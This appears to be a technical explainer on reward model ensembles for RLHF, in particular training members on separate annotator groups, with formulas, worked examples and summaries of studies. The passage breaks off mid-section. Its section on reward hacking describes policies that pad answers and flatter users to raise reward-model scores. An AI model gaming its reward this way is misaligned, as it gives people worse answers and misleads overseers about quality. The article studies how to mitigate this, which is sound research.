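# Reward models trained on separate annotator groups as a source of ensemble diversity

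## What is a reward model ensemble, and why must its members disagree?

A reward model is a function trained to give numerical scores to an AI system's responses, with higher scores for the responses people prefer. A reward model ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same response, together with a rule for combining their scores into one. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training a language model to follow instructions and avoid harm. A language model trained against a single reward model tends to exploit that model's mistakes, so developers add others. If the ensemble members make different mistakes, their disagreement on a response serves as a warning that some of the scores may be wrong.

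In most ensembles, the members differ by chance because they learn from the same judgments but start from different random numbers. A designer can instead train each member on the judgments of different people, so that disagreement between members can also reflect differences between those people.

### From comparisons to a reward

The raw material of RLHF comes from annotators, people who compare or rate responses. Typically an annotator reads a prompt $x$ and two responses, $y$ and $y'$, and picks the better one. To turn such choices into scores, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. *RewardUQ* (2026), a study from ETH Zurich that compares ways of estimating how uncertain a reward model is, gives it in this form:

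$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the score, and the left side is the probability that an annotator prefers $y$. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead for $y$ gives about 73%, and a three-point lead gives about 95%. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$ over all pairs, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected.

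The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every score leaves each predicted choice unchanged, so two reward models can agree about every comparison and still produce different scores. Some of the spread in scores across an ensemble may therefore come only from arbitrary offsets. *RewardUQ* addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that pulls scores towards zero.

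The next step trains the policy, the language model whose responses the reward model scores. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), repeatedly samples responses and nudges the policy towards those with high scores. It also charges for straying from the starting model $\pi_{\text{init}}$, so that the quantity the policy $\pi$ learns to maximize is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)}$$

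The average of the logarithm over the policy's own responses is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly this divergence is penalized. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) restates the known solution to this problem, in which the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{init}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$.

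Because of the exponential, small errors in a reward model can do a lot of damage. If the reward model overrates a response by one point, that response's probability grows by an extra factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to a correctly scored response. This factor is about 7 at $\beta = 0.5$ and about 22,000 at $\beta = 0.1$. Optimization favors high-scoring responses, including those that score high only because the reward model overrates them.

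### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or overoptimization, means raising a reward model's score without improving the quality the score is meant to measure. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) describe how the score and the true quality usually rise together at first, but then the quality falls while the score keeps rising.

In one of their samples, a policy trained with PPO against a single reward model was asked for the airport closest to Seattle. It named the right one, then added sentence after sentence about the airport being a major hub for several airlines. The reward model had apparently learned to score long answers highly regardless of their content. Hahami and colleagues list both padding and flattery of the user as documented symptoms. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on a different remedy, the problem is worst when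 the reward model is too small or has too little training data.

Larger reward models and more data help, but a larger reward model needs a larger pretrained language model, which is expensive to produce. An ensemble only requires fine-tuning several copies of an existing model, which is partly why Coste and colleagues proposed it.

### Three rules for combining scores

Let $r_1, \dots, r_k$ be the scores that $k$ members give to the same response. Coste and colleagues tested three ways of reducing them to one number:

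$$R_{\text{mean}} = \bar r = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i} r_i$$

$$R_{\text{WCO}} = \min_i r_i$$

$$R_{\text{UWO}} = \bar r - \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_i (r_i - \bar r)^2$$

Worst-case optimization (WCO) uses the lowest score any member gave a response as its reward. Uncertainty-weighted optimization (UWO) uses the mean score minus a multiple $\lambda$ of the variance. This subtracted term is a disagreement penalty, which grows with the spread of the members' scores.

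Take two responses and an ensemble of five, with $\lambda = 0.5$ (the numbers are invented):

| | Five scores | Mean | Minimum (WCO) | Mean − 0.5 × variance (UWO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response A | 2.2, 2.1, 2.0, 1.9, 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.99 |
| Response B | 4, 4, 4, 3, 0 | 3.0 | 0 | 1.8 |

B has the higher mean score, but A has a much higher minimum because one member gave B a zero. UWO scores A slightly higher, though B wins if $\lambda$ is below about 0.42. When $\lambda$ exceeds 1.25, B's combined score is negative, which is lower than the score any of the five members gave it.

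Hahami and colleagues show that all three rules are versions of one expression. Imagine an adversary who may shift weight among the members towards those with low scores but must pay, in KL divergence, for departing from equal weights. The worst this adversary can do to a response is

$$-\beta \log \Big( \frac{1}{k} \sum_i e^{-r_i/\beta} \Big)$$

When $\beta$ is very large, the adversary leaves the weights unchanged and the expression equals the mean. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, all the weight moves to the lowest score and the expression approaches the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is the mean minus $1/(2\beta)$ times the variance, which is UWO with a particular $\lambda$. The normal approximation is poor for response B. At $\beta = 0.25$ the exact expression gives 0.40, but the variance formula gives −1.8, which no reweighting of the five scores can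 produce.

They still recommend the variance formula as a default for small ensembles, because finer features of a distribution cannot be estimated reliably from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71% with five members, so a penalty computed for any one response is at best a rough estimate.

None of the three rules can correct an error that every member makes. If all five overrate a response by the same amount $e$, the mean, the minimum and the UWO score all rise by $e$, because the variance is unchanged. For example, a padded response that deserves a 1 but gets a 4 from every member scores 4 under all three rules. Taking the minimum protects against an overestimate only if at least one member does not share it, and the variance penalty helps only if members overrate by different amounts. Hahami and colleagues note reports of the minimum doing worse than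 the mean when members are few or too alike. Members fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model may well be too alike, which is why there is interest in making them differ.

### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues ran what they describe as the first study of ensembles against overoptimization in RLHF for language models. Measuring overoptimization takes many judgments of true quality, which are expensive to collect from people, so they used a design from Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a much larger reward model replaces the human annotators. This "gold" model, with 7 billion parameters, labelled the training pairs and later graded the finished policy. The reward models under test had between 7 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and the policy had 1.4 billion.

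Each ensemble had five members, all trained from the same pretrained model on the same 46,000 prompts with the same settings. Only the random seed differed, which changed the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training data. Even this small amount of diversity helped. One reason, shown in an appendix, is that some individual reward models led to overoptimization and others did not. Accuracy on held-out comparisons didn't predict which ones would, and the member with the worst validation loss was among those that did not. A developer with a single reward model therefore can't know whether it will lead to overoptimization.

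One of the team's two optimization methods was best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged. It generates $n$ responses to a prompt, with $n$ up to 12,500 here, and returns the one with the highest reward-model score. Without label noise, all three combining rules improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average single reward model. With noise, the gain reached about 75% ("up to 70%" in the abstract). WCO and UWO showed no overoptimization in either condition, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

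With PPO, WCO and UWO reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a small KL penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which hurt performance. Under noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance of the members' scores about two and a half times, as the policy drifted towards responses that some members scored too highly. With UWO, the variance rose by only about 20%.

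These are solid gains, though the percentages make them look slightly larger than they are. With the gold model as judge, the PPO policy trained with UWO beat policies trained on single reward models in 63% of head-to-head comparisons under noise. The models are also small by later standards.

How Coste and colleagues simulated noise matters more than the size of the gain for the question of whose judgments an ensemble represents. Annotators in real projects agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time. To imitate this, Coste and colleagues reversed the gold model's preference on 25% of the pairs. Every comparison in their experiment therefore has one correct answer, the gold model's, and when the ensemble discounted a response because its members disagreed, it could be discounting only error. The experiment supports penalizing disagreement under that condition. Real annotators may disagree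 because they are careless or because they want different things, and flipped labels can represent only carelessness.

### Why researchers read the spread as ignorance

Statisticians distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more or better data could reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the labels that more data of the same kind would not remove. If a coin is known to be fair, the uncertainty about its next flip is entirely aleatoric, but if its bias is unknown, there is also epistemic uncertainty, which observing more flips could reduce.

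For a predicted choice the two add up. Write $Y$ for the label (1 if the annotator prefers $y$, 0 otherwise), $X$ for the prompt with its two responses, and $\theta$ for the parameters of a reward model, which vary from member to member. *RewardUQ* gives the standard decomposition:

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y \mid X, \theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}$$

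Suppose five members all predict a 50% chance that the annotator picks $y$. They agree, so the epistemic term is zero and the aleatoric term is 0.25. Now suppose they predict 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%. The average is still 50% and the total is still 0.25, but the epistemic term is now 0.128 and the aleatoric term is 0.122. An ensemble can distinguish these two cases, which a single reward model that predicts 50% cannot do. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) calls ensembling the standard approach to estimating epistemic uncertainty.

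When all members learn from the same labels, their disagreement can reasonably be read as a sign of too little information. Members with different random starts should give nearly the same scores where the data are sufficient, but their scores scatter where the data are sparse because each member extrapolates differently. Noisier labels also widen the scatter, as Coste and colleagues observed, because each labeled pair then carries less information. In both cases, more labels would narrow the scatter.

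Ensemble members can disagree widely even when they are trained on the same data. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, trained ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, all on the same set of about 50,000 pairs. On each of four benchmark sets, the median variance of the ten scores for a preferred response exceeded 3, a standard deviation of more than 1.7 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a response that leads by 1.7 points has an 85% chance of being preferred. The gap between the preferred and rejected responses' scores also varied across the ten, so arbitrary offsets, which shift all of a member's scores equally, cannot explain all of the variation. The members disagreed because of limited data and the randomness of training, not because annotators' opinions differed between them, and this is the kind of disagreement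 a penalty should target.

*RewardUQ* states the assumption behind this reading, which is that a single deterministic reward function generates all the preferences and any randomness in the labels enters only when the annotator makes a choice. Under that assumption, reward scores contain no aleatoric uncertainty, so any spread among members must come from ignorance about the one true function.

### When the members learn from different people

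If people don't all share one reward function, the result of the decomposition depends on whose labels train each member. Suppose the five earlier predictions of 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10% are the actual shares of people who prefer $y$ in five equally large rater pools, where a rater pool is a set of annotators recruited or grouped together. If a developer mixes the labels from all five pools and trains every member on the mixture, then with enough data all five members predict near 50%. The differences between the pools are then counted in the aleatoric term, and a disagreement penalty has no effect. If each member trains only on its own pool, the members predict 90%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 10%, and the same differences of opinion are counted in the term labelled epistemic.

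The label no longer fits, because more data from each pool would measure that pool's preferences more precisely, and the term would approach 0.128 instead of zero. The remaining disagreement may reflect a value difference, meaning that people want different things from a response and still do when they are attentive, correctly informed and asked again. It may also come from a pool whose annotators were hurried or confused. In a real ensemble, random variation in training adds further disagreement, and the penalty formula uses only the total.

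Researchers have already applied such penalties to disagreement between people. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, computes one variance across an ensemble of learned value estimates and another across simulated annotators, and uses both to reduce the weight of the reward. The method assumes that the expected error in the reward is bounded by a quantity that grows with each variance. This is plausible if annotators give noisy measurements of a single quantity, as Singha models them, but it has no obvious justification if they want different things.

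Banerjee and colleagues name diversity of opinion as a separate source of variation in scores. In one set of experiments, they asked large language models to stand in for a diverse public and give a range of likely scores for a text's aesthetic value, with a wide range where people would disagree strongly. Their prompt said there are "no right or wrong answers". They then converted the width of the range into a variance and used it as they had used the spread among their ten scoring layers, so a higher variance made training hold the policy more strongly to its original behaviour. Training therefore treated a text that divides readers the same way as a response the reward models had failed to learn about.

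The scores for response B in the table above (4, 4, 4, 3 and 0) could reflect either an error or a real difference in annotators' preferences. If all five members learned from the same labels, at least one must be wrong about B, and caution is sensible. If the fifth member learned from people who consistently dislike responses of that kind, all five scores may be accurate. The minimum and the variance penalty each lower B's score by the same amount in both cases.

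## How are reward models trained for known annotators or groups?

To train an ensemble member on the judgments of particular people, a developer has to know who made each judgment. Many preference datasets lose this information when their makers merge several annotators' choices by majority vote. An anonymous number for each annotator is enough to preserve it, and a short survey can add group labels such as gender or country. Each record then has the form $(h, x, y^+, y^-)$, where $h$ is the annotator or rater pool, and the goal is to learn a score $r_h(x,y)$ for each $h$. Without such labels, the developer must first infer groups from the choices.

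*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two responses that split the public 51 to 49. A reward model that scores responses the same way for everyone has to favor one of them, so 49% of users always get the answer they like less. A separate score for each person would let everyone have the answer they prefer. The available designs differ mainly in how much of the model is shared across people.

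### A separate model for each pool

The most direct approach is to train a separate reward model on each annotator's or group's comparisons. These models share only the pretrained language model they start from, so one group's preferences can't influence the scores from another group's model. However, each group has to supply enough comparisons to train a whole model.

Researchers tried this with classifiers, which assign labels to text, before reward models. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) used 27,665 posts from the social network Gab that 18 annotators had marked as hate speech or not, with about three annotators per post. The researchers trained 18 classifiers, one on each annotator's labels, and took a majority vote of their predictions. They compared this ensemble with a single classifier trained on majority labels, and with a model that has one shared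 encoder, which turns a post into a list of numbers, and a small output layer, or head, for each annotator. All of these models started from BERT, a language model from 2018.

| | F1 on the majority label | F1 on individual labels | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier, majority labels | 57.3 | – | 20.5 |
| 18 separate classifiers | 53.5 | 60.9 | 158.4 |
| Shared encoder, 18 heads | 59.5 | 63.2 | 22.3 |

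The separate classifiers had the lowest F1 when predicting the majority label. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a classifier misses hateful posts or flags harmless ones. The separate classifiers also took about seven times as long to train as the model with a head for each annotator. Davani and colleagues attribute their low F1 to uneven data. Annotators labelled about 4,800 posts on average, but some labelled far fewer, and their classifiers were weak.

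Separate reward models do well when each person supplies a lot of data. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets, each with five to eight users and 53,000 to 333,000 comparisons. Separate reward models came second overall, and the best method beat them by at most 6%. They also worked for a simulated user who agreed with the majority only 33% of the time, while an ordinary reward model failed to predict that user's choices.

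Most of this evidence comes from artificial users, though. Only one of the three datasets records human choices, those of five annotators who compared summaries of Reddit posts. They agreed with the majority 81 to 87% of the time, and nearly every method, including the ordinary reward model, performed about equally well on their choices. The artificial users in the other two datasets disagree far more and never contradict themselves.

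Training on one person's choices can also damage abilities the reward model already had. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and fine-tuned it on individual users' choices. On the two artificial datasets, its accuracy on safety and reasoning tests fell by up to 20%. In an ensemble, such damage would add disagreement unrelated to what the users want.

A new person has no reward model under this design. Dong and colleagues tried giving new users the reward model of the existing user with the most similar preferences, but this was only marginally better than an ordinary reward model. Someone who belongs to an existing pool can use that pool's model, but it works only as well as the pool's average preferences match their own.

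### A shared encoder with one head per annotator

In the model with heads, every label updates the shared encoder, so each head benefits from posts its annotator never saw. This explains how the model could outperform the separate classifiers while taking less than two minutes longer to train than a single classifier.

Each annotator's head still needs enough labels to train on. Davani and colleagues repeated the experiment on Reddit comments that 82 annotators had labelled for six emotions. In the training set, 29 annotators had fewer than 1,000 labels and six had fewer than 100. Because each emotion was rare, some heads had no positive examples. The model did worse than the single classifier on four of the six emotions. When the researchers kept only the 53 annotators with more than 1,000 labels, it did better on four of the six, although the ranges of the results overlapped. A new annotator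 needs a new head, and these results suggest that training one from scratch takes many labels when the emotion or other target is rare.

Davani and colleagues also tested whether the variance of the predicted labels matches the disagreement among the annotators. On the Gab posts, every design that predicts each annotator separately tracked disagreement better than two standard measures of a single classifier's uncertainty. The 18 separate classifiers did slightly better than the shared encoder, even though they predicted the majority label less well. The shared encoder's correlation was similar to the 0.47 of a model trained to predict disagreement directly.

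A correlation of 0.47 accounts for about 22% of the variation in measured disagreement. Part of the remaining variation comes from the measurement. With three labels on a post, the variance can only be 0 (all agree) or 0.22 (two against one), so it's a crude estimate of how a larger group would split.

The variance of the predictions reflected the model's uncertainty as well as differences between people. It correlated at between 0.53 and 0.7 with the standard measures of a single classifier's uncertainty. It averaged 0.170 on posts where the model with heads got the majority label wrong and 0.049 where it got the label right. High variance therefore marked posts that divide people and posts the model was likely to get wrong, and many posts may be both.

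### The annotator's identity as an input

A third design uses a single model with no separate part for each annotator. The model receives the text and a description of the person whose judgment it should predict.

Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a classifier of this kind with the methods that film services use to predict a viewer's ratings. Their data were 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity from 0 to 4 by five people from a pool of 17,280. The model combines three embeddings, which are lists of numbers learned during training: one for the comment, one for the individual annotator and one for the annotator's groups, such as race, gender and political affiliation. Most annotators had rated only about 20 comments, far too few to train a separate classifier or even a separate head for each. Because annotators with similar habits can have similar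 embeddings, the model can use one annotator's ratings to help predict another's.

On new comments, the model's predictions missed an individual's rating by 0.61 points on average. An ordinary classifier, which predicts the same rating for every annotator, missed by 0.90. A version given each annotator's groups but not their identity missed by 0.81, so group membership accounted for only about a third of the improvement. The gain was largest for people whose ratings the ordinary classifier predicted poorly. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

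A user of the system specifies a jury, for example six women and six men. The system draws annotators who fit the description, averages their predicted ratings, repeats this with many draws and reports the median result. On comments that ten people had rated, Gordon and colleagues found that the average of the ten predicted ratings differed from the average of the actual ratings by 0.27 points, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary classifier's prediction. The average of only ten ratings depends on who the raters are, and only the jury model receives that information.

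The jury's error is 0.27, smaller than the individual error of 0.61, because some mistakes cancel out in the average. If the ten errors were independent, averaging would reduce the error to about 0.19. The higher actual error suggests that the model makes some of the same mistakes about everyone, as one would expect when all the predictions come from one network.

A jury requires someone to state whose views count and by how much, unlike a minimum or a variance penalty. When content moderators composed juries for a hypothetical platform, 14% of the classifications changed. A new person has no individual embedding, so the model can use only their group memberships. The error of 0.81 gives a rough idea of how much accuracy is lost as a result.

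With reward models, the way the identity enters matters a great deal. Dong and colleagues tested a simple version that puts a user's number in front of the prompt. On the dataset with the sharpest conflicts between users, it failed to learn individual preferences, and adding training data did not help. The method that performed best overall gives each user a learned embedding and trains on a mixture of two losses, one for the specific user and one for a generic user:

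$$-\alpha \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u) - (1-\alpha) \log P(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u_0)$$

Here $u$ is the user who made the choice, $u_0$ is the generic user, and $\alpha$ sets the weight given to individual differences. The generic part lets the model apply what it learns from one user's data to others. It may also make its predictions for unusual users too close to those for everyone else, since this method only partly captured the preferences of the user who usually disagreed with the majority, while a separate reward model captured them well.

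### Shared features with personal weights

Barreto and colleagues propose a reward model in which people share a set of features and differ only in how much they value each one:

$$r_h(x,y) = \langle \phi(x,y), w_h \rangle = \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_{h,i}\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

The function $\phi$ is a language model that turns a response into $d$ numbers, and $w_h$ is a list of $d$ weights for person $h$. One feature might correspond to brevity, which some people like and others dislike. Training learns $\phi$ and all the weights together from the labelled comparisons, so nobody has to name the features in advance. If $d$ is too large, the model may in effect become a set of independent reward models, and what it learns will not generalize to other people.

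For a new person, the developer freezes $\phi$ and fits only the weights $w_h$ to a few of that person's choices. This is ordinary logistic regression, so the fit can't get stuck in a poor local optimum. In the experiments, about 30 choices were enough. With ten, the model predicted new users' preferences correctly around 70% of the time. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten choices brought no improvement, which suggests that the features must be learned by training on data that identifies the annotators.

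The annotators in these experiments were simulated. Each liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length or number of adverbs, so their preferences fit the formula exactly. For a more realistic test, Barreto and colleagues used existing reward models as stand-ins for people and kept only examples on which more than two of them disagreed with the majority. With 50 choices from a new stand-in, their model matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

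Dong and colleagues found that Group Preference Optimization also adapts quickly. It trains a small network on many users to predict a person's choices from a few examples. On one of the artificial datasets, it came close to the accuracy of a separate reward model trained on 100,000 comparisons after seeing only 30 to 300, but it failed on the dataset with the sharpest conflicts.

How well any of these models serves people outside the training data depends on how many annotators there were, as well as on how many judgments they made. For $m$ annotators with $n$ judgments each, Barreto and colleagues derive a limit on how far a model's average loss on the training data can be from its average loss over the whole population. When $m$ is large, the main part of that limit is

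$$\sqrt{\frac{2g}{m}\left(\frac{A}{n} + B\right)}$$

$A$ is the variance of the loss within one annotator's judgments, averaged over annotators. $B$ is the variance of average loss between annotators, and $g$ depends only on the level of confidence required. More judgments per person reduce $A/n$, but only more people reduce the contribution of $B$. If $A$ and $B$ are equal, 10,000 judgments from ten people give a value more than nine times as large as 10,000 judgments from a thousand people. An ensemble built on a few prolific annotators may therefore fit those annotators very well but predict other people's judgments poorly.

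### Why the scores can't be compared directly

An ensemble has to combine scores from the reward models trained on each pool, but these scores may not be comparable because each Bradley-Terry model's scores contain an arbitrary constant. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that this constant can differ from prompt to prompt, because training only compares responses to the same prompt. For any function $C(x)$ of the prompt $x$, the scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + C(x)$ therefore fit the data equally well.

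Suppose member 1 prefers response A to response B by one point, and member 2 prefers B by one point. The rows below show three sets of invented scores that express exactly these preferences.

| Member 1 (A, B) | Member 2 (A, B) | Minimum (A, B) | Mean − 0.5 × variance (A, B) | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 1 | B |
| 2, 1 | 5, 6 | 2, 1 | 2.4, 0.4 | A |
| 0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 0.5 | −0.5, −0.5 | −0.125, −0.125 | Tie |

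The second row differs from the first only in that member 2's scores are five points higher, yet the winner changes under both rules. The minimum ranks responses by whichever member has the lower scores. The mean doesn't have this problem, because adding a constant to one member's scores raises the mean of every response to a prompt equally.

Like *RewardUQ*, Eisenstein and colleagues deal with this by adding a centering term to the training loss. For each pair the loss becomes

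$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

where $\eta$ is a small positive number. The added term is smallest when the two scores sum to zero, as in the last row of the table, where the tie correctly reflects two equal and opposite preferences. They designed it for ensembles whose members differ only in their random seeds and learn from the same pairs. Rater pools may have compared different responses, and then a score of zero can stand for a higher level of quality in one pool than in another.

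Centering also does not change the spread of the scores. When a pool's annotators pick the better response less consistently, its reward model learns a smaller gap between the two scores and so has less influence on the ensemble's mean. These annotators may care just as much as those in other pools, but more of them may be hurried.

### Correcting for how people use a rating scale

Reward models can also learn from ratings of single responses. Models trained this way have no free constant, because the rating scale fixes the value of each score. But annotators use scales differently. On a 100-point scale, some rate nearly every response between 60 and 80, while others use the whole range.

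Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, a workshop paper, corrects for this after training. The method starts from one reward model $\hat r$ trained on everyone's choices and assumes that annotator $j$ turns its score for response $i$ into a rating by

$$s_{ji} = \alpha_j\, \hat r(x_{ji}) + \beta_j + \varepsilon_{ji}$$

The offset $\beta_j$ is the rating the annotator gives to a response with a score of zero, the slope $\alpha_j$ is the number of rating points they add per point of score, and $\varepsilon_{ji}$ is noise. If one annotator has an offset of 60 and a slope of 5, and another has an offset of 40 and a slope of 15, a response with a score of 1 gets a 65 from the first and a 55 from the second, even though both ratings match what the shared reward model predicts.

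Estimating a slope from a handful of ratings is unreliable, so the method moves each estimate part of the way towards the population average, a procedure called shrinkage:

$$\hat\alpha_j = \omega_j\, \alpha_j^{\text{own}} + (1-\omega_j)\, \alpha_{\text{pop}}, \qquad \omega_j = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + V_j}$$

Here $\alpha_j^{\text{own}}$ is the slope fitted to annotator $j$'s ratings alone, $\tau^2$ is the variance of true slopes across annotators, and $V_j$ is the sampling variance of $\alpha_j^{\text{own}}$, which falls as the annotator gives more ratings. If $\tau^2$ is 4 and $V_j$ is 12, the annotator's own estimate gets a weight of 25%. With twelve times as many ratings, $V_j$ falls to 1 and the weight rises to 80%. The offset is weighted in the same way.

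Raj tested this on PRISM, a public dataset in which people from 75 countries rated chatbot responses from 0 to 100. Across 1,394 annotators, using one slope and offset for everybody gave a root mean squared error of 25.5 points on held-out ratings. Fitting each annotator separately reduced the error to 23.7 without shrinkage and 23.3 with it, the latter 8.58% below the common fit. Most of the gain came from the offsets, which alone reduced the error by 7.46%, while slopes alone reduced it by 0.74%. Correcting offsets helped even when Raj shuffled the reward scores, so much of the benefit comes from knowing how high each person's ratings usually are.

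The correction left the model's accuracy at predicting which of two responses a person prefers unchanged at 68.3%, because a positive slope and an offset can't change the order of two scores. The method therefore makes the sizes of scores more comparable but doesn't learn that two people rank responses differently. It needs at least five ratings from a new person to beat the common fit, and with about three it does worse. It also made predictions worse for 28% of annotators. Estimates for people with few ratings move furthest towards the average, which is a particular risk for people from groups that the data underrepresent.

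A low offset is also ambiguous. Someone whose ratings are always ten points below average may be a strict grader or may be less satisfied with everything the chatbot writes. Subtracting the offset removes the difference in both cases, so a developer who does this before combining scores is assuming that the difference does not reflect the annotator's values.

Adjusting for demographic group was a poor substitute for adjusting for each annotator. Raj tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics and English fluency explained the annotators' slopes and offsets. Only the link between gender and the offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation.

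### Do demographic groups produce different models?

A small average difference between groups could still change a model trained on one group's ratings. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* with 1,095 people from the United States and Germany. Each person used a five-point scale to rate five responses to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated responses 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did.

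The researchers then fine-tuned seven language models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The experiment therefore shows how group ratings affect a finished policy, but gives only indirect evidence of how they would affect a reward model. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the results and agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

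In further experiments, Ali and colleagues varied the rating scale, the handling of disagreement and the training algorithm. The table gives the difference between the two options in each comparison, averaged over the seven models.

| Comparison | Quality | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Women's or men's ratings | Toxicity | 0.035 |
| Liberals' or conservatives' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.049 |
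| White or Black participants' ratings | Emotional awareness | 0.046 |
| Five-point or two-point scale | Toxicity | 0.044 |
| All ratings or majority vote | Toxicity | 0.084 |
| All ratings or unanimous ones only | Toxicity | 0.203 |
| DPO or GRPO | Toxicity | 0.139 |
| DPO or GRPO | Emotional awareness | 0.055 |

GRPO (group relative policy optimization) is a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled responses to the same prompt. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, and models trained on liberal or White participants' ratings scored higher for emotional awareness. All three group differences were statistically significant. On toxicity, the training algorithm and the handling of disagreement had two to six times the effect of the raters' gender, while the choice of scale had only slightly more effect than gender. On emotional awareness,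 the choice of algorithm had about the same effect as the choice of group, so technical choices clearly mattered more than the choice of group only for toxicity.

People disagreed on about 85% of the responses, so keeping only unanimous ratings discards most of the data, which alone could explain the weak result. Lack of data is a less likely explanation for the weak result of majority voting. Averaging the ratings also leaves one label per response, yet it reduced toxicity by 0.229 compared with the untrained models, nearly as much as keeping every rating (0.242) and much more than majority voting (0.158). Unlike a majority vote, an average retains some of the minority's view. The experiments measured only toxicity, as rated by GPT-4o-mini, and not how well the models matched what the participants wanted.

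Annotators within each group also disagreed considerably. Ali and colleagues measured agreement on toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black participants. In jury learning, too, most of the improvement came from information about the individual annotator rather than the group. A reward model trained on one demographic group would therefore average over considerable disagreement within that group, which the spread between such models would not capture.

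## How can distinct preference groups be found without labels?

Many preference datasets contain no demographic information, and when one does include it, the categories may not match the way preferences divide. *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization* (2026) grouped annotators by how they had judged whether tweets were sexist. Among the 174 men and 174 women who labelled English tweets, it found no significant link between an annotator's cluster and gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. It tested each characteristic separately, so combinations might still matter. But an earlier study it cites also found that demographic attributes explained only about 8% of the variation in such judgments.

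Without labels, a developer can look for groups in the annotators' choices. If each choice is tagged with an anonymous annotator ID, the developer can cluster annotators who choose alike. If the dataset holds only vote counts, such as three of four annotators preferring response A, the developer can't assign anyone to a group but can still train a set of reward models whose preferences split in the same proportions as the votes.

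### Clustering annotators by their choices

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, look for groups with expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method for data with a missing piece. Here the missing piece is each annotator's group. If the groups were known, training a reward model for each would be easy, and if the reward models were known, so would assigning annotators to them. The algorithm starts from a guess and alternates between the two tasks:

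1. Start with $K$ different reward models, where $K$ is the number of groups the developer expects.
2. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
3. Retrain each reward model on the choices of its own annotators.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the assignments settle.

In step 2, annotator $h$ goes to the group

$$u(h) = \arg\max_{u} \sum_{(x,y^+,y^-) \in D_h} \log \sigma\big(r_u(x,y^+) - r_u(x,y^-)\big)$$

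where $D_h$ is the set of choices $h$ has made and $r_u$ is the reward model of group $u$. Suppose an annotator has made three choices. Reward model 1 gives them probabilities of 80%, 70% and 60%, and reward model 2 gives them 50%, 90% and 40%. The products are 0.336 and 0.18, so the annotator joins group 1.

If a reward model initially fits one group's preferences slightly better than the other models do, it is assigned more annotators from that group, and training on their choices improves the fit further. The starting models have to differ for this to work, because identical models would fit every annotator equally well.

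### Why one reward model fails a minority

Chakraborty and colleagues also prove what they call an impossibility result for training on a single reward model. With enough data, a reward model trained on everyone's choices learns the weighted average

$$p(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sum_u \eta_u \, p_u(y \succ y' \mid x)$$

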